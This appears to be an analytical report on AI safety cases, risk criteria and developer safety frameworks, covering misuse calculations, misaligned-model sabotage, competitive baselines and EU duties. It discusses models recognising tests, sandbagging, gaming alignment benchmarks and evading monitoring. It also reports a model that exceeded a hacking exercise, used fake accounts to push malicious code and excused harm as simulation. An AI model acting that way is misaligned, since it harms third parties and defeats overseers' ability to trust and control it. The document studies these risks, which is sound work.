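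Another piece of evidence may be out of date. The example assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models have since become better at recognising tests, so a developer would need new evidence for this assumption.

### Objections from safety engineers

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and address only whether it is safe to release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it passed its tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the data.

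This criticism applies to the example by Clymer and colleagues, which includes testing throughout deployment but hardly covers how the developer built the model. Including the model's development would strengthen the case, since a model that never learned about a pathogen is less dangerous when its classifiers fail.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. They see a related worry in the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

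Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and work less well when the risks are numerous or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so a thorough-looking document may create a false sense of safety. A developer could partly guard against this by listing the risks the case does not cover and leaving a larger safety margin for them.

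### Google's factors and the written justification

At Google, a safety case supplements a broader assessment of residual risk. For misuse, Google's framework suggests several factors to consider in that assessment, most of which correspond to a quantity in the simple calculation.

| Google's factor | What it affects in the calculation |
|---|---|
| How well the mitigations work | Share of help that gets past the safeguards |
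| How likely misuse is, and how serious | Attempts and severity |
| Whether the model may improve after the assessment | Added chance of success, and the safety margin |
| Whether someone may get around or disable the mitigations | Share of help that gets past, and the safety margin |
| How widely Google releases the model | Attempts |
| How often similar misuse has happened, and with what results | Attempts and severity |
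| What other companies' models can do and how well they are protected | The baseline for measuring added risk |

For models that can speed up AI research, Google also considers the model's propensities. These are sensible factors, but Google's framework says only that the assessment "could" take them into account, and gives them no weights. Google considers its mitigations adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", which leaves open what level is acceptable.

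Measure 7.2 of the Code requires developers to explain such decisions in writing. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send the AI Office a report containing:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
- a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

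Samwald and colleagues also require the developer to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more. An official who reads the samples may notice, for example, that the grader counted a useful answer as a refusal.

The conditions that would make the justification fail are most useful if someone can check them. In the example with independent failures, the estimate was 0.1 expected deaths a year and the limit was 0.5. All else equal, the justification fails if attempts rise from 20 to more than 100 a year, or if more than 0.5% of the model's help gets past the safeguards. The developer could monitor both, although it would probably notice only some of the attempts. To preserve its safety margin, it should act well before either figure reaches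 its threshold. A condition like "if the threat landscape changes significantly" would be much less useful, because the developer could always argue that the change was not significant.

OpenAI's framework similarly commits the company to documenting why the risks are acceptable and when they may stop being acceptable. The company draws on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts.

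### Whether judgement makes the criteria too flexible

Google and OpenAI both allow for judgement. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google assesses mitigations "holistically" and wants them to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It explains that some subjective analysis is unavoidable while the science of AI risk assessment is developing.

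A developer could adjust the criterion to suit the result. If red-teamers break a model's safeguards much faster than expected, a reviewer who wants to release the model can put more weight on the small number of past attacks. If there have been many attacks but the safeguards hold, the same reviewer can emphasise the safeguards. Each decision might sound reasonable, but a company that reasoned this way would never withhold a model. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to find arguments for what they already want to do.

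The word "proportionate" is also ambiguous. In the Code, the effort put into assessing and mitigating a risk should be proportionate to the risk, so a more dangerous model needs closer scrutiny. Google's version also takes innovation into account, which could allow a model's benefits to justify a higher residual risk. The Code's recitals also stress the precautionary principle for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully.

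A rigid rule can produce the wrong answer when tests are unreliable. For example, a rule based only on Astra's perfect ExploitBench score would not have accounted for the possibility that the model had seen some of the answers. A fixed rule might also lead to the opposite and worse mistake of approving a dangerous model whose most worrying ability did not exist when the company wrote the rule.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into hard standards. Safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets companies explain how they will meet them in their particular circumstances. But the process in established safety engineering still includes setting an acceptable level of risk and formally documenting the risks.

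This suggests setting the limit on acceptable risk separately from assessing the evidence. A developer needs judgement to estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how far to trust a test, but it needs much less to decide how much risk it will accept, and it can decide that before it sees the results. It can also decide in advance who will make the decision, which factors they must consider and what happens if the evidence is unclear. Reviewers could then demand stronger safeguards than the rules require, but would need written reasons and an outside opinion to accept weaker ones.

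Judging by the public record, the companies deserve some credit for choosing stricter safeguards for Opus 4 and GPT-5 under uncertainty, even though these cost money and annoyed some users. However, those decisions were about which tier of safeguards to apply, and both companies still released their models. Outsiders know much less about how the companies judged the risk that remained. Developers could make this easier to assess by publishing how often their reviewers departed from what the tests indicated, and whether they did so to tighten or relax safeguards.

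## Mitigations against a misaligned model

The calculation for biological attacks started with the number of people who would attempt one, but if the danger is that the model itself will do something harmful, there are no attackers to count or ban. A misaligned model need not be malicious. In its report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, models that do so only in some situations, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high.

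Methods for preventing misuse are poorly suited to misaligned models. Risk tiers measure a model's capability, not its propensity to cause harm, so they can't show whether alignment training, the developer's main mitigation, has worked. A model that can hide a flaw in a program from expert reviewers would stay in the same tier even if training made it far less likely to do so.

The evidence is also less reliable. When red-teamers fail to get past a filter, the developer gains evidence about the filter, but a model that behaves well in a test of its own conduct may have done so because it recognised the test. Models also write some of the code and analysis that developers use to judge them. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

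### Three developers' criteria

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a criterion for this danger.

| Level | Which models reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 1 | Reliably complete multi-step tasks below expert level, and deceive people only in narrow tests that prompt them to |
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of their written reasoning |
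| OpenAI Tier 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, and are so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that they are evading control |
| Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level | Understand their situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their significantly undermining human control |
| Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings | Have extensive access to sensitive assets, do work that people rely on heavily, and could plausibly carry out sabotage |

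OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. Each tier combines skill with stealth, so it is unclear which tier fits a model that is as skilled as an expert but bad at hiding what it does. Tier 3 is also hard to test for, because OpenAI could no longer trust its monitoring to show whether a model was evading control. It would have to instruct the model to evade monitors in an experiment where staff could check by other means what it had done. The public framework sets no specific safeguards for any of these tiers.

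Google's wording is more cautious, because a model reaches the level as soon as Google can't rule out the danger. Google can still accept the risk if mitigations have reduced it far enough, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. Google therefore lets evidence about propensity replace safeguards. This is reasonable in principle, since a trustworthy model needs less supervision, but evidence about propensity is the hardest kind to trust.

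Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. The strong argument it requires covers only irreversible sabotage with potentially catastrophic results. According to the policy, such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. If a reviewer found a hidden flaw and removed it in time, the criterion would probably still be met. This criterion addresses the worst outcome more directly than OpenAI's or Google's, but it is so narrow that a model could break into several companies' computers without violating it.

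### Cannot, would not, or would not get away with it

A developer can argue that a model is unable to carry out serious sabotage, that it would not try, or that people would notice and stop it in time. The second argument has no equivalent in safety cases for misuse, because training a model doesn't change the intentions of the people who would misuse it.

To show that a model is incapable of hidden sabotage, the developer has to test the skills that such sabotage requires. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at whether the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It also considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

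The argument that a model is unable to carry out sabotage is convincing when the sabotage has many steps that all have to go right. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) found its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would need long, reliable work and evasion of detection, but less reassuring about others. However, this protection can disappear quickly as models become more reliable. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake, but at 99.9% the chance is 82%.

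The argument also requires tests that are hard enough for the model to fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, having seen it misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

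To show that a model would not attempt sabotage, the developer can examine its behaviour in staged situations, its record in real use and the way it was trained. Researchers can also try to make a model misaligned on purpose. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models as part of its case. This is only weak evidence, since a huge training run may accidentally produce misalignment that researchers failed to produce in a small experiment.

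Training can also make evidence about a model's alignment less reliable. If a developer penalises alarming passages in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to omit them without otherwise changing its behaviour. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists such problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, including exposing the models' reasoning to grading pressure. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

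The remaining argument is that people would notice sabotage and stop it. The developer can restrict the model's access, review its work and monitor its actions. To test whether these measures are enough, the developer can instruct a capable model to attempt harmless sabotage and count how often the attempts succeed, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Monitoring works best against sabotage that takes many attempts. Suppose it catches 1 attempt in 10, and each attempt has the same independent chance of detection. A model that has to try 50 times has a 0.5% chance of never being caught. If one attempt is enough, the chance is 90%. A capable model might also wait until monitoring is weak. Detection must also come early enough to prevent the harm. Staff can remove a hidden flaw from a program, but they can't recall weights that the model has copied to someone else's computers.

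### When a model recognises a test

A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned in a way that makes it attempt sabotage in 1% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. An aligned model never attempts sabotage. The developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no attempts. If q is the chance that a misaligned model would produce such a clean record, the chance that this model is misaligned is now

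0.05q ÷ (0.05q + 0.95)

| Share of tests a misaligned model would recognise | Chance that it would pass all 1,000 (q) | Chance that this model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.0002% |
| 90% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 4.5% |

In the last case, the misaligned model would mistake only about ten of the 1,000 tests for real use, so the developer learns almost nothing from them. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI has done, makes tests harder to recognise, but few ordinary conversations give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage.

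Recent tests show how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The mitigation worked if better training was the reason, but if the models recognised that they were being evaluated, their good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

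A model may also behave worse because it believes it is in a simulation. In an analysis of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

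A monitor that took the model's written reasoning at face value could therefore have mistaken an excuse for the model's real reason. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) names two alignment issues behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also points out that the models never stopped trying to solve their exercises, which is some evidence against a hidden plan.

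### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three kinds of argument:

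- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. The expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
- Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. If hidden misalignment affected everything, this would be only "somewhat likely".

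Anthropic's confidence about the worst case therefore rests largely on the belief that such a model is improbable. The claims also depend on one another. A lack of visible misalignment is reassuring only if models can't easily hide it, so strong covert capabilities would make both Anthropic's alignment tests and its monitoring less trustworthy.

Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It adds that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and propensities may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes in such an assessment, but its approval isn't independent evidence of its own safety.

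Two months later, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the low rating was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

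Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR had raised similar concerns before. In March, METR (2026) warned that test recognition might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Evidence that appeared after the model's release persuaded it, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have such evidence.

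Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes in the October review but did not alter its conclusions. Anthropic already concedes part of the criticism in its policy. It expects to keep meeting its criterion for misaligned models, but says it can't guarantee this because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic has also given METR more access. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The new access should let METR examine evidence that the August report left out, though outsiders may still not see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most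 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### What happens when inability no longer holds

A low rating may not last if it depends mainly on what models can't do. The next example multiplies the chances that a model can carry out hidden sabotage, that it is inclined to, and that nobody stops it. The numbers are invented, except for the chances of misalignment, which come roughly from the calculation about test recognition.

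| Situation | Able | Inclined | Not stopped | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 2% | 2% | 20% | 1 in 12,500 |
| More capable model, with everything else unchanged | 80% | 2% | 20% | About 1 in 310 |
| More capable model that also recognises more tests and evades more monitoring | 80% | 4.5% | 60% | About 1 in 46 |

The overall chance rises 40-fold when only the model's ability improves, and 270-fold when that improvement also weakens the other protections. The model in the last row may be no worse behaved than today's, but its clean test record is weaker evidence of good behavior.

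This change may come soon. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. That threshold doesn't cover sabotage, but a model that can do more of a researcher's work will probably also get more access and more opportunities to interfere.

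A developer therefore needs to strengthen its other arguments before it loses the argument from inability. It could decide in advance which test results would mean it can no longer rely on a model's limitations. Once a model produced those results, the developer would have to show that its monitoring catches capable models that are trying to evade it, and that its evidence about propensity doesn't depend on tests the model can recognise.

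A single assessment before release is also poorly suited to a danger that grows with internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that repeating such company-wide assessments was much more promising for misalignment than examining one model at release. Cotra cautions that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, so assessments would have to be frequent.

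If the developer can't make a strong argument by then, it can still reduce the model's access. A model that can't change security software or the next model's training data has fewer ways to cause irreversible harm, whatever its propensities. The developer would lose some of the model's most valuable work, so it may be tempted to accept a weaker argument instead.

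## Whether other developers' models change what is acceptable

A developer tempted to accept a weaker safety argument can often point to a competitor that has already done so. Whether this matters depends on the criterion for acceptable risk. An absolute criterion requires the risk from a model to stay below a limit, whatever other companies do. Under a relative criterion, the model's marginal risk must be small, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists because of other models and tools.

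Suppose attackers using a new model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic. The model exceeds an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000. But if anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, most of these attackers would get the same result without the new one, and releasing it might add only 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. It would then be within a relative limit of 1 in 10,000.

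Most estimates of how much a model helps an attacker use a baseline, so it matters whether that baseline changes over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. For its High tier in biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. A competitor's release can make a model look safer if the baseline includes today's models, but not if the baseline is fixed, as these two are.

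Judging a model's risk relative to other available models is sometimes sensible. Blocking a request achieves little if the answer is freely available elsewhere, and it still inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic reasoned this way when it called the Fable 5 bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. But if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger.

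### Relative reasoning in the frameworks

Google lists other companies' models among the factors it may consider when judging residual risk. OpenAI is more specific. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements under three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
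- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it also makes the company's minimum standard depend on how careful that developer is. Competitors' models can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from those models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to that judgement.

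The EU Code's rule on a "similarly safe or safer model" also compares models, but for the narrower purpose of saving developers from repeating tests on models that have hardly changed. It doesn't allow a developer to accept more risk because a competitor has. Under the rule, a developer may compare a new model with a reference model, normally one that has passed the full risk assessment. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer has no reason to expect a materially greater risk, it can skip some work, such as having independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually have to use one of its own.

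The Code does consider other models in its security commitment. It exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

### Anthropic's promise and its exception

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company moving away from an absolute criterion. In version 2.2 of its policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were impossible, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

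Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this exception had grown. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, a competitor's weaker safeguards could be enough to justify loosening them.

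Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, and with it the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates its plans that don't depend on what others do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy required Anthropic to protect weights against state-backed thieves at higher thresholds, but this is now only a recommendation.

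Since the old promise already had an exception, the main change is to the default. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future mitigations and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to justify doing less, and anyone who wants it to do more has to make the case.

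### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the main argument for the change. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Society should care about the total risk from all developers' models, and no single developer controls it.
2. As models become more capable, adequate mitigations may be so difficult that a developer insisting on them alone would have to pause.
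3. Some competitors would continue with weaker protections.
4. Those competitors would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
5. This loss could increase the total risk by more than the pause reduced it.
6. A responsible developer should therefore not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

Anthropic has some evidence for the second step. Its announcement of the new policy cited a RAND report that calls the highest level on RAND's security scale "currently not possible" and says reaching it will likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached its thresholds, but it found the policy climate increasingly focused on competitiveness. It also found the thresholds too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. For example, it supported a long laboratory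 trial on biological risk, but the results were unclear and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

The third step is a prediction. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. How much a company would lose by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of what a company would lose in a year-long pause.

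The argument depends most on the fifth step, which a calculation with invented numbers can make clearer. Suppose the careful developer's models create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and everyone else's models together create a 3 in 1,000 chance. A pause that removed the first risk would make the world less safe only if it raised the second by a fraction x such that

3 × (1 + x) > 4, or x > 1/3

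The pause would have to make everyone else's models more than a third riskier. This could happen if customers moved to less protected models, or if competitors stopped copying the careful developer's safeguards. But the policy contains no estimate of the effect, and a company is likely to overrate its own good influence. Every developer that believes it is more responsible than its competitors could use the same argument to justify continuing.

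Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows that a developer shouldn't make an unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has made three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

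| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
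| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that these commitments omit the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. He expects that Anthropic would then proceed as long as it considered its own mitigations sufficiently better than the competitor's.

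If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry's models is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little risk, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with competitors and explain how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

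### The debate over the change

Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to version 3.0. They think dropping the implied promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that concludes the risk is too high but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

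They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had kept its existing mitigations, and its new risk reports cover some internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed. A new public roadmap sets non-binding safety goals. In their view, Anthropic might have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and honoured it. If it had kept the promise but relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one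 that the company would not follow.

This is a good argument against an insincere promise, but being honest about a model's risk doesn't reduce it, and a company can still impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

thezvi is much more critical. He argues that the old safety levels mattered because they tied Anthropic's hands. The company would either have had to provide the safeguards even if they proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Under version 3.0, Anthropic judges its own arguments, and he thinks that a company can always convince itself if the release is important enough. He also fears that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He welcomes the board's and the trust's power to block a decision, but wants it to cover every substantial increase in capability.

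His objection about self-persuasion seems stronger than his claim that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments. Anthropic has to publish risk reports every three to six months and maintain its existing safeguards, and outsiders can at least check whether it publishes the reports. But neither commitment would stop Anthropic from releasing a more dangerous model.

### How risk can grow without a breach

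A relative criterion can fail even if every developer follows it. Suppose all frontier models together create a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and each new model may add up to 10% of the existing risk. Suppose also that five developers each release two models a year, older models remain available, and society's defences don't improve. The table compares this moving baseline with a fixed one, under which each model may add up to 10% of the original risk.

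| Time | Releases | Total risk, moving baseline | Total risk, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 2 years | 20 | 6.7 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 years | 30 | 17.4 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

After three years with a moving baseline, the risk is 17 times its starting level, even though every developer has followed the rule. The rule allows the thirtieth model alone to add 1.6 in 10,000, more than the entire risk at the start. A fixed baseline slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

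An absolute limit on total risk would stop it. With a limit of 5 in 10,000 and a moving baseline, the seventeenth release would exceed the limit. But the company making that release could reasonably complain that its competitors had used up the allowance. A limit on total risk therefore works only if developers agree on how to divide it or a regulator decides for them. An absolute limit on each model has a similar weakness, because a hundred models that each meet it could still be too dangerous together.

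The risk might grow more slowly, because defences improve and an attacker who already has one good model gains little from another. If Anthropic keeps its promise to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, its reports should at least make the growth easier to notice.

### Proposals for a shared limit

In late 2026, leading developers began discussing limits that several companies could adopt. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that shared rules are needed to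 prevent cautious companies from falling behind. The same problem led Anthropic to weaken its promise, but OpenAI's leaders propose to solve it by agreement.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier. Companies would each adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

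Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because developers could raise a limit only by showing that their safeguards had improved, whereas under a relative criterion a competitor's carelessness can be enough to raise it. But companies have no limit to comply with until someone sets the first one.

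On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks the aim should be to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a limit should not be based on loss alone.

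The main weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's post. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would treat them as equal. Kaplan warns that it would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so losses of 0.8 at two companies aren't equivalent.

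Developers could fix the comparison by having an outside body test every model on the same secret text. They would also need to test the finished models to account for reinforcement learning.

Another option is to limit the resources that go into making models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the computing power companies use for such work, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research and serving customers. Because companies could relabel their work to avoid the limit, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss ones that speed up progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers data that could support such a limit, including how the company divides its computing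 power and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures from inside the company.

Computing power is probably easier to audit than loss. But as training methods improve, a company can build a more capable model with the same computing power, so a fixed allowance would gradually become less strict.

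## Legal duties, outside review and compliance

The shared limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to discuss would be voluntary. Developers already have some binding duties, mainly under the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws. The AI Act requires them to assess and reduce severe risks, and California requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither law specifies how much risk is acceptable.

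### Duties under the AI Act

The main duties are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
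- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are so general that a developer could not work out from them how many tests to run or when to hold back a model. The Code of Practice supplies that detail, but the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that creates no obligations of its own. Developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, and the Commission then mainly checks whether they follow the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

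CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the benefit of signing the Code a "presumption of conformity". Article 55 gives that presumption only to developers who comply with official European standards, so signing the Code makes compliance easier to prove but does not guarantee it. A signatory that ignored the requirement in Measure 4.1 to define risk tiers would not automatically break the law, but it would need another way to show that it had assessed its risks properly.

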